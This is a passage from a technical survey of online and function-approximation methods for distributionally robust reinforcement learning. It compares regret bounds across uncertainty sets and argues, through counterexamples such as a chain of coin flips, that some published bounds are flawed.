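The TV bound is better than the one for hard sets by a factor of √S. He and colleagues explain that the penalty version does not need the step that covers all value functions. The hard-set proof probably doesn't need that step either, so the gap may not reflect a real difference between the two models. The χ² bound is worse than the one for hard sets by up to a factor of H.

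For KL, the penalty removes p_min from both the bonus and the bound but introduces a factor exponential in H/β. When H = 100 and p_min = 0.001, a hard set of radius σ = 0.1 has a factor H/(σp_min) of 10⁶. The penalty's factor, βe^(H/β), is about 2 × 10⁵ at β = 10 and 2 × 10⁹ at β = 5. The penalty therefore does little to improve the guarantee for a user who wants strong protection over a long horizon. The lower bound of order √(C_vr K) also holds for penalties.

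The computational gain is clearer, since with TV and KL penalties each backup is a single average instead of a search over a dual variable. In the FrozenLake experiments, the χ² versions were slower than the TV and KL ones, and the hard χ² set was the slowest. For TV, the hard set took only slightly longer than the penalty, because He and colleagues computed the worst case by sorting the states and moving probability from the best to the worst.

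### Is the ratio needed at all?

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, argue instead that rarely visited states cause no difficulty under KL and χ² sets, and they state regret bounds that require no limit on the ratio. The published version is titled *ORVIT*, after its algorithm, Optimistic Robust Value Iteration.

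Like OPROVI-TV, ORVIT uses upper and lower estimates of each value and a bonus that depends partly on the variance of the next value. For KL sets, the bonus contains the smallest positive transition frequency in the data, as the DRVI-LCB penalty does, so the algorithm does not need p_min as an input. The table lists the stated bounds.

| Set | Stated regret of ORVIT | Stated lower bound |
|---|---|---|
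| χ² | √(H⁴(1 + σ)SAK) | √(H⁴(1 + σ)SAK) |
| KL | √(H⁴e^(2H²)SAK/(p_min σ²)) | √(H⁴SAK/σ²), with an extra factor that differs between the theorem and the comparison table |

A chain of coin flips is a counterexample to the χ² bound for long horizons. If the bound were correct, it would settle the problem for these sets, because it has no C_vr, has a better dependence on S than ORBIT's, and matches its own lower bound.

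Suppose an episode starts on a path that gives no reward. In each of the first H − 2 periods, the process stays on the path with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to a state that gives a reward of 1 in every remaining period. If the process is still on the path in period H − 1, one of two actions leads to the rewarding state and the other to a state that gives no reward. The learner does not know which action leads to which state.

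A χ² adversary with σ = 1 can raise a probability from 1/2 to 1, so the worst kernel always keeps the process on the path. The robust value is then 1 with the right action and 0 with the wrong one. Under the nominal kernel, the learner reaches the choice between these actions with probability 2^(−(H−2)) per episode. At H = 100, it has only a 3% chance of reaching it in 10²⁸ episodes. Until then it can only guess, so its expected regret is nearly 5 × 10²⁷ in at least one version of the problem. With S = 3 and A = 2, the stated bound is about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ before constants and logarithms. Those factors cannot explain the discrepancy, because it grows exponentially with H.

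The mistake in Ghosh and colleagues' proof appears to be in the step that bounds the gap between the upper and lower estimates. They drop the lower estimate from the worst-case backup, so the remaining term exceeds the gap at the next state by the average lower estimate, which is positive. They then apply the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality as if these excesses averaged zero, but their sum can grow in proportion to K.

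The factor 1 + σ is still correct for a single transition, because Σ p(s')²/q(s') is at most 1 + σ for any p in the χ² ball around q. A state reached in one step therefore has u²/d of at most 1 + σ, however rare it is, and causes regret of order at most √((1 + σ)K). In the three-state chain, for example, u²/d is 4 although u/d is 20.

Over a whole episode, these limits multiply to (1 + σ)^(H−1), and the coin-flip example comes within a factor of 1 + σ of that bound. Splitting the sum in ORBIT's proof into √(Σ u²/d) and √(Σ d/n) replaces C_vr with this bound. When σ is at most 1/H, the bound stays below e, so a learner with a χ² set needs no assumption about the ratio. At σ = 0.1 and H = 100, however, the bound is about 12,500.

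The coin flips are consistent with the KL bound only because e^(2H²) is so large. At H = 10, this factor in the number of episodes is about 10⁸⁷, far more than C_vr in most problems with so short a horizon. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the exponential to the structure of KL sets and cite other KL bounds with exponentials in H. Shi and Chi's offline bound, which has p_min but no exponential, suggests that the exponential can be avoided in some settings.

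The lower bounds also establish less than the comparison table implies. In the KL case, the denominator is 1 − p_min in the theorem but p_min in the table. The proof's construction gives 1 − p_min, which hardly changes as transitions become rarer. All the hard problems have three states, and S is the number of such problems, so the bounds do not show how regret grows with the number of states.

Ghosh and colleagues tested ORVIT on the gambler's problem and on a 4 × 4 FrozenLake, with episodes of 40 and 80 periods and ten runs of each algorithm. The radius σ was 0.05 for χ² and 0.1 for KL. ORVIT had lower robust regret than ORBIT and than UCB-VI, a standard non-robust algorithm, and it needed fewer episodes to reach a given accuracy. Its advantage grew with episode length. These results support ORVIT as a practical method, but they could hardly have exposed the problem with the bound, because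 (1 + σ)^(H−1) is only 47 at σ = 0.05 and H = 80.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, a later paper by the same three researchers, describes transitions as a bottleneck when they matter in the worst case but rarely occur in training.

### Can the learner know the ratio?

Ghosh and colleagues object that nobody can know C_vr in advance, which is largely true. A learner who knows p_min can derive only a very loose upper bound. In one transition, a χ² adversary can multiply a probability by at most 1 + √(σ/p_min), which is 11 for σ = 0.1 and p_min = 0.001. Over nine transitions, the bound grows to 11⁹, or more than two billion.

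Estimating the ratio from data fails when the ratio matters most. The estimate requires the visit frequencies of the rarest states and each policy's worst kernel, which depends on the values of those states. In the three-state chain, the critical state has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 100 episodes. If it does not appear, the estimated KL or χ² set contains no transition to it, and the estimated ratio is 1 instead of 20.

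Even the exact ratio can exaggerate the difficulty. Suppose each coin's probability on a long path can shift only from 0.5 to 0.7, as with a KL radius of 0.082. After 50 flips, the ratio for the end of the path is about 20 million. But the worst-case probability of reaching it is only about 2 in 100 million, so a wrong decision there loses almost no expected reward.

A learner can decide when to stop without knowing the ratio C_vr. Algorithms that keep an upper and a lower estimate, such as ORVIT, can compare the two at the starting state after every episode. If the confidence bounds are valid, the difference limits how far the current policy is from the best robust one. The learner can continue until the difference is below ε, and C_vr affects only how long that takes. In the coin example with H = 100, the difference would stay large for as long as any computer could feasibly run.

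## 2024 to 2026: function approximation with online data

ORBIT and OPROVI-TV give every state-action pair its own bonus. In a large state space, these bonuses would hardly shrink because almost every pair the learner visits is new. A learner that uses function approximation has to estimate its uncertainty about unseen states from the states it has seen. In a robust problem, it also has to estimate its uncertainty under a transition kernel that never generates its data.

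### Optimism in linear models

*Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Xu, 2024), which predates their offline paper, combines function approximation with online data. It uses d-rectangular TV sets, which keep the robust backup linear. Its algorithm, DR-LSVI-UCB, is the optimistic counterpart of DRPVI. The algorithm estimates each factor's worst-case value in the same way, but adds the term β Σ_i φ_i(s, a) √( (Λ_h^{−1})_{ii} ) where DRPVI subtracts it, and chooses the action with the highest total.

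The guarantee requires a fail state, which serves the same purpose as the zero minimum in the proof for OPROVI-TV but applies to each factor separately. Estimation errors accumulate only along paths that the learner takes, so the bound contains no visitation ratio.

Later in 2024, *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* improved the rate with the We-DRIVE-U algorithm. Like VA-DRPVI, it gives more weight to transitions whose next value varies little. It also recomputes its policy only about dH log K times in K episodes, while DR-LSVI-UCB does so after every episode. The table omits constants and logarithms.

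| Result | Average shortfall over K episodes | Episodes at d = 10, H = 100, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DR-LSVI-UCB | d²H²/√K | 10¹²/ε² |
| We-DRIVE-U | dH min{H, 1/σ}/√K | 10⁸/ε² |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | d√H min{H, 1/σ}/√K | 10⁶/ε² |

The remaining gap is a factor of √H in the shortfall, or H in the number of episodes.

Even with fail states, nominal data in these models may not reveal how a row splits into factors. Suppose the first period offers two actions, each of which leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0.6. Action A mixes factors 1 and 2 equally, and action B mixes factors 3 and 4 equally. For one action, one factor always leads to the better state and the other always leads to the worse state. For the other action, both factors lead to each state with equal probability. The learner doesn't know which action is which.

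With σ = 0.2 and a fail state worth zero, the adversary lowers the values of the two separated factors to 0.8 and 0.48, so that action has a robust value of 0.64. It lowers the value of each fair coin to 0.6, so the other action has a robust value of 0.6. Both actions produce identical data, so the learner cannot discover which is better by interacting. In at least one version of the problem, it loses 0.02 per episode on average, however long it plays.

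After n trials of an equal mixture of two factors, the bonus of an ordinary linear method shrinks as 1/√n, but the sum in the robust bonus never falls below about 0.7. The shortfall can therefore shrink as 1/√K only if the learner's own data separate the factors that matter. Liu and Xu's offline bounds require full feature coverage, which ensures this separation.

### Staying close to a reference policy

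DR-LSVI-UCB and We-DRIVE-U have to find the best action in every state they meet. This is easy with ten actions, but not when an action is a set of continuous joint torques. Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, replace the maximization with a gradual preference for better actions. They subtract (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the reward in every period, where π_ref is a given reference policy and η here sets how freely the learner may depart from it. The best policy then has the form

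π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp(ηQ(s, a)).

In the last period of the shop example with a TV radius of 0.2, ordering one unit is worth 6 and ordering two is worth 5. If the reference policy chooses each with probability 0.5 and η = 1, the regularised policy orders one unit with probability 0.73. Its expected profit is 5.73, and its value after the penalty is 5.62. As η grows, the policy approaches the ordinary robust choice of ordering one unit.

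Robust dynamic programming still works with this penalty, both for d-rectangular TV sets and for a version that penalizes the adversary for deviating. Gu and colleagues' algorithm, DR-RPO, updates the policy by the formula above and adds an exploration bonus. Its average shortfall is of order d²H²/√K, the same as for DR-LSVI-UCB and larger than for We-DRIVE-U. They tested DR-RPO on a simulated linear MDP.

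A reference policy is useful when a safe controller or an established medical treatment already exists, because the learner can start from it and stay near it. However, the penalty for departing from it changes the objective. With A actions and a uniform reference policy, the penalty is at most (log A)/η per period, so the best regularised policy loses at most (H log A)/η of robust value. For ten actions and 100 periods, keeping this bound below 1 requires an η of about 230. No such general bound holds for continuous actions, since the reference policy may almost never choose anything close to the best action.

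### Adding new episodes to a fixed dataset

A learner that already has a dataset may not need an exploration bonus. *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar, 2024) studies this hybrid setting. It uses the penalty-based model, in which the adversary incurs a penalty of λ per unit of divergence. Its hybrid algorithm, for TV penalties, repeatedly fits a Q-function to the fixed dataset and all new episodes, plays the greedy policy for that function, and adds the resulting transitions to the data.

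To see what each source of data supplies, let f be the estimated value of the starting state and π the policy the learner plays. The loss splits into

(best robust value − f) + (f − robust value of π).

The left-hand difference is large if the estimate is too low along the path of the best policy. New episodes might never correct this, because a greedy learner avoids actions that look bad, so the fixed dataset has to cover that path. The right-hand difference is large if the estimate is too high along the path of π, and playing π produces the data that reveal the error. With recorded runs that reach the far end of the 20-step corridor, the learner would not have to discover the route, and its own episodes would correct overestimates of other routes.

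Ghosh, Atia and Wang give the guarantee as a total shortfall over K episodes of order

max{C, 1} (λ + H) √(d³H²K).

C measures how well the dataset covers the best policy, and d is the dimension of a structure that limits how many ways the value estimates can be wrong. The bound also requires function classes that nearly contain the right values and dual variables. For TV, the requirement on dual variables should be easy to meet. If the lowest value is zero, the penalized backup is E[min(v, λ)], so the best cap is the constant λ and a single recorded next state gives an unbiased target. Ensuring that C is finite is harder. If the dataset omits an action that the best policy needs, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

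### Counting surprises

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* aims to learn without linear features or a prior dataset. Its measure of difficulty extends the *Bellman-Eluder dimension*, which Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi introduced for ordinary reinforcement learning in 2021.

The learner has a class F of candidate Q-functions. If a candidate f were correct, each f_h would equal the Bellman backup of f_{h+1}. The difference between the two is the candidate's Bellman error, ξ_f. Playing a policy lets the learner estimate the average of ξ_f over the states and actions that the policy visits. This average may be small under every policy played so far but large under a new one. The Bellman-Eluder dimension counts how often that can happen.

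More exactly, a new policy is independent of the earlier ones at scale ε if some candidate satisfies

Σ over earlier policies of (average ξ_f)² ≤ ε²,  but  |average ξ_f| > ε under the new policy.

The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of policies in which each policy is independent of all earlier ones at the same scale, which can be any value of at least ε.

If a lock has 1,000 possible codes and each of 1,000 candidates predicts a different one, each failed attempt rules out at most one candidate, so the dimension is about 1,000. If the reward is a linear function of ten known features, about ten well-chosen tests determine it, so the dimension is about ten, up to logarithmic factors. For a table of values, the dimension is at most about SA.

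The robust version replaces the standard Bellman backup with the robust Bellman backup, but it still averages over the states that each policy visits under the nominal kernel.

### RFL-φ

The algorithm, Robust Fitted Learning (RFL-φ), covers divergences of the form D(p, q) = Σ q(s') φ(p(s')/q(s')). Here φ is the function that defines the divergence, not a feature. KL uses φ(t) = t log t, for example, and χ² uses (t − 1)². With φ*(y) for the maximum of ty − φ(t) over t ≥ 0, the worst expected next value is

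max over η ≥ 0 and ν of { ν − ησ − η E[φ*((ν − v)/η)] }.

The formula has two dual variables, whereas Robust Fitted Q-Iteration, which handles only TV, has a single cap. As in that method, a regression fits both variables for all state-action pairs at once. Each episode has four steps.

1. For a candidate f, let v(s') = max_{a'} f_{h+1}(s', a'). Choose functions η(s, a) and ν(s, a) from a class G to maximize the average over the data of ν − ησ − ηφ*((ν − v(s'))/η). Adding the reward to this expression gives a target for each recorded transition.
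2. Keep f only if, in every period, the squared error of f_h against these targets is within β of the smallest squared error that any function in the class achieves.
3. Among the remaining candidates, choose the one that assigns the highest value to the starting state.
4. Play its greedy policy for one episode and add the transitions to the data.

The random next state adds noise to the targets that no function can fit, so step 2 compares each error with the smallest one, which removes most of that noise. This produces a confidence set of whole value functions, which replaces separate bonuses. If the true robust Q-function stays in the set, the value chosen in step 3 is at least the best robust value. Then either the policy nearly achieves the chosen value, or the candidate has a Bellman error that new data can reveal. The dimension limits how many times the second case can occur.

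Step 3 is hard to carry out. A class of functions with 20 parameters, each limited to ten settings, contains 10²⁰ candidates, and each needs its own regression for the dual variables. No efficient method is known for searching such a set when the candidates are neural networks.

### The regret bound

Let D be the robust Bellman-Eluder dimension at scale 1/√K, and let L be log(|F||G|KH/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of error. Let B be an upper limit on the size of the dual expression in step 1, and ε_dual the error from using G instead of all possible dual functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the stated regret is of order

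H√(DBLK) + B√(HLK) + ε_dual.

The H√(DBLK) term comes from exploration and the B√(HLK) term from learning the robust backup. Neither contains the number of states or actions directly. For d-rectangular linear models, D is about d, and Ghosh, Atia and Wang obtain the following bounds.

| Set | B | Stated regret in the linear case |
|---|---|---|
| TV | H min{H, 1/σ} | dH² min{H, 1/σ}√K |
| χ² | H(1 + √σ) | dH²(1 + √σ)√K |
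| KL | Hσ | dH²σ√K |

The TV bound is larger than that of We-DRIVE-U by a factor of H. In the tabular case, D and L are both about SA, so the exploration term is about HSA√(BK). With 100 states, ten actions, H = 100 and σ = 0.1, this term is about 3 × 10⁶√K, while the leading term for OPROVI-TV is 10⁴√K. Bounds are normally looser in this way for methods that have to work with any function class.

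Two of the linear claims have flaws. As σ goes to zero, so does the KL bound, but the problem becomes an ordinary linear MDP, in which every learner has regret of order √K on some instance. Step 1 fits one pair of dual variables to each state and action, which gives the worst case for a ball around the whole row, but a d-rectangular set needs separate dual variables for each factor. In the example with two actions, the regression would give both a value of 0.6, although one has a robust value of 0.64.

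### Whether the bound can do without coverage

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* presents the dimension as a measure that needs no assumption about coverage. It does assume the following:

- The adversary cannot create transitions that the nominal kernel lacks, which for TV sets takes an extra assumption such as fail states.
- F is closed under the robust Bellman backup.
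- For every policy, G contains dual functions whose average error over that policy's nominal visits is at most ε_dual.
- The dual expression stays within the limit B.

None of these conditions limits how much more often a state occurs under the worst kernel than in training. The chain of coin flips that contradicts ORVIT's χ² bound meets all of them if every state-action pair has its own feature and both classes include every function of the pair. The dimension is then at most about SA = 6. At H = 100 and σ = 1, the stated linear bound after 10²⁸ episodes is about 10¹⁹, ignoring constants and logarithms, but the learner's expected regret can be nearly 5 × 10²⁷.

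The error appears to lie in the lemma that converts regret into Bellman errors. Let P^π be the worst kernel for the policy π that is greedy for f. The lemma's starting point is sound:

f_1(s_1, π(s_1)) − V^{π,σ}(s_1) ≤ Σ_h (average of ξ_f in period h when π runs under P^π).

The last step of the proof replaces this average with the one under the nominal kernel, without adding a term to account for the difference. In the coin example, suppose f overrates the wrong action by 1 in the decisive state at the end of the path and is consistent everywhere else. The process always reaches that state under the worst kernel, so the sum is 1, the true loss, whereas the sum under the nominal kernel is 2^(−98).

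The dimension cannot make up for this, because it also averages over visits under the nominal model. At scale 1/√K, an error in the decisive state does not affect the dimension until K exceeds about 10⁵⁹. A rarely visited state therefore makes the problem look simpler even though it makes the problem harder.

An earlier version of the work, which treats only TV sets and calls the algorithm RFL-TV, does charge for the change of kernel. It defines a *robust coverability* coefficient C_rcov, which is the supremal visitation ratio under another name. Its regret bound is of order

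C_rcov H² min{H, 1/σ} √(LK) + C_rcov ε_dual.

This grows in proportion to the ratio, whereas ORBIT's bound grows with the square root of the ratio. With a factor like this, the bound for χ² sets would no longer conflict with the coin example.

TV sets with fail states may not need the factor, because their worst kernel makes no other state more likely than it is in training. The average absolute Bellman error under the worst kernel is therefore at most the average under the nominal kernel, if the candidates assign the fail states their known value of zero. However, the proof for RFL-φ bounds the signed average, in which an overestimate in one state can cancel an underestimate in another. A version that uses absolute errors could probably be correct for these sets.

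Both versions also seem to undercount the dual error. It can affect the backup in every period of every episode, so it should add about HKε_dual to the regret instead of appearing once. A fixed error in the function class would then leave a fixed shortfall per episode, as it does in the bound for Robust Fitted Q-Iteration.

### Tests on Cartpole

Ghosh, Atia and Wang tested a neural-network version for TV uncertainty sets on Cartpole. It explores by acting at random, always at the start of training and 5% of the time from episode 200 onwards, and has no confidence set or optimistic choice. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the exploration rule in the theorem.

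They trained for 500 episodes with three random seeds and compared the results with those of non-robust methods, including the standard deep Q-network (DQN). The maximum total reward per episode is 500.

| Change at test time | RFL-TV | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 20–50% of actions replaced at random | 30–60% above DQN | 15–30% above the best non-robust method |
| Pushing force reduced by 40–80% | about 150–400 | DQN below about 260 |
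| Pole length from 25% to 200% of normal | close to 500 | about 330–480 for the best non-robust method |

The choice of settings probably makes these results look better than they should. The slack parameter was the one that performed best for each kind of change, and the radius was 0.6 for random actions but 0.5 for the other two. Ghosh, Atia and Wang say the radius was the one that performed best in the unchanged environment, but that criterion alone would have given the same radius for every test.

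The published pseudocode raises a further doubt. For a dual value g and next value v, define

t = (g − v)_+ − (1 − σ)g.

In the theory, g minimizes the average of t, and −t is the worst-case next value. The pseudocode instead has g push t towards zero and uses v + t as that value. Setting g to zero makes t zero for any radius, which reduces the update to ordinary Q-learning. If the program matches the pseudocode, some of its advantage may come from something other than the robust backup.

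RFL-TV also earned more reward than OPROVI-TV, by 100–400% with σ = 0.6 when 30–70% of actions were random. An approximate method cannot achieve a higher robust value than an exact robust planner on the same model. The difference may arise because OPROVI-TV needs a table and so has to divide Cartpole's continuous states into cells. It may also arise because the tests apply particular changes rather than the worst case.

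### Several agents

In a *robust Markov game*, several agents act at the same time, and their joint action determines the probabilities of the next state. Each agent i has its own reward and radius σ_i, and evaluates a joint policy by its own robust value. The agents share one nominal kernel, but each has a different worst kernel.

Robustness can mean that a competitive game is no longer zero-sum. Suppose two shops compete for one customer per period, and the customer goes to each shop with probability 1/2. Exactly one shop makes a sale, so their expected sales add up to 1. With a TV radius of 0.2, each shop's expected sales are 0.3 in its own worst case, so the two robust values add up to only 0.6. A gain for one shop is no longer an equal loss for the other, so methods designed for zero-sum games don't apply directly.

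Researchers look for an equilibrium in a game because a single best policy usually doesn't exist. In a *Nash equilibrium*, the agents choose their actions independently and none can improve its robust value by changing only its own policy. It is hard to compute in general, even for two agents and one period. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium* (CCE), the agents can coordinate through a shared random signal. A CCE requires only that no agent would gain by deciding to ignore the signal before seeing it, and a linear program can find a CCE in each state.

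The usual regret for a game adds up, over episodes, the largest gain that any agent could have made by deviating:

Regret(K) = Σ_k max_i [ max over π_i' of V_i^{(π_i', π_{−i}^k), σ_i}(s_1) − V_i^{π^k, σ_i}(s_1) ].

Here π_{−i}^k stands for the other agents' policies in episode k. If this regret grows more slowly than K, a joint policy drawn at random from those played is close to an equilibrium on average.

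*Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (November 2025) studies learning a robust CCE in models with d-rectangular sets. It shows that learning by interaction can fail in these games too, and avoids this by making a minimal-value assumption like that of Lu and colleagues. Its algorithm, DR-CCE-LSI, has regret of order dH min{H, 1/min_i σ_i}√K for feature maps that satisfy an extra condition. This is the rate of We-DRIVE-U with σ replaced by the agents' smallest radius. The example with two indistinguishable actions shows that some condition on the features is necessary even for a single agent.

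*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) analyzes general function classes using a separate visit distribution for each agent, obtained by following a fixed joint policy under the kernel that is worst for that agent. The error in the agent's estimated value is then a sum of robust Bellman errors along this path. This starting point is correct, but RFL-φ's proof later departs from it. A concentration lemma controls how well each candidate value function fits the observed data, allowing for the error from learning the dual variables.

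The learner observes transitions from the nominal kernel, so a regret bound must still relate these data to the states each agent would visit under its own worst-case kernel. The data can cover those states well for one agent and poorly for another. For example, when two shops compete, a state in which one goes bankrupt may be rare in training but decisive for that shop's robust value, while its rival's worst-case kernel makes the same state even rarer.

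Computation is also harder than with one agent. The concentration lemma in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* covers every pure joint policy, which fixes an action for each agent in each state and period. Two agents with five actions each, in a game with ten states and a single period, have 25¹⁰, or about 10¹⁴, such policies. The statistical argument can cover them all because it depends only on the logarithm of their number, but evaluating each one would take too long to be practical.
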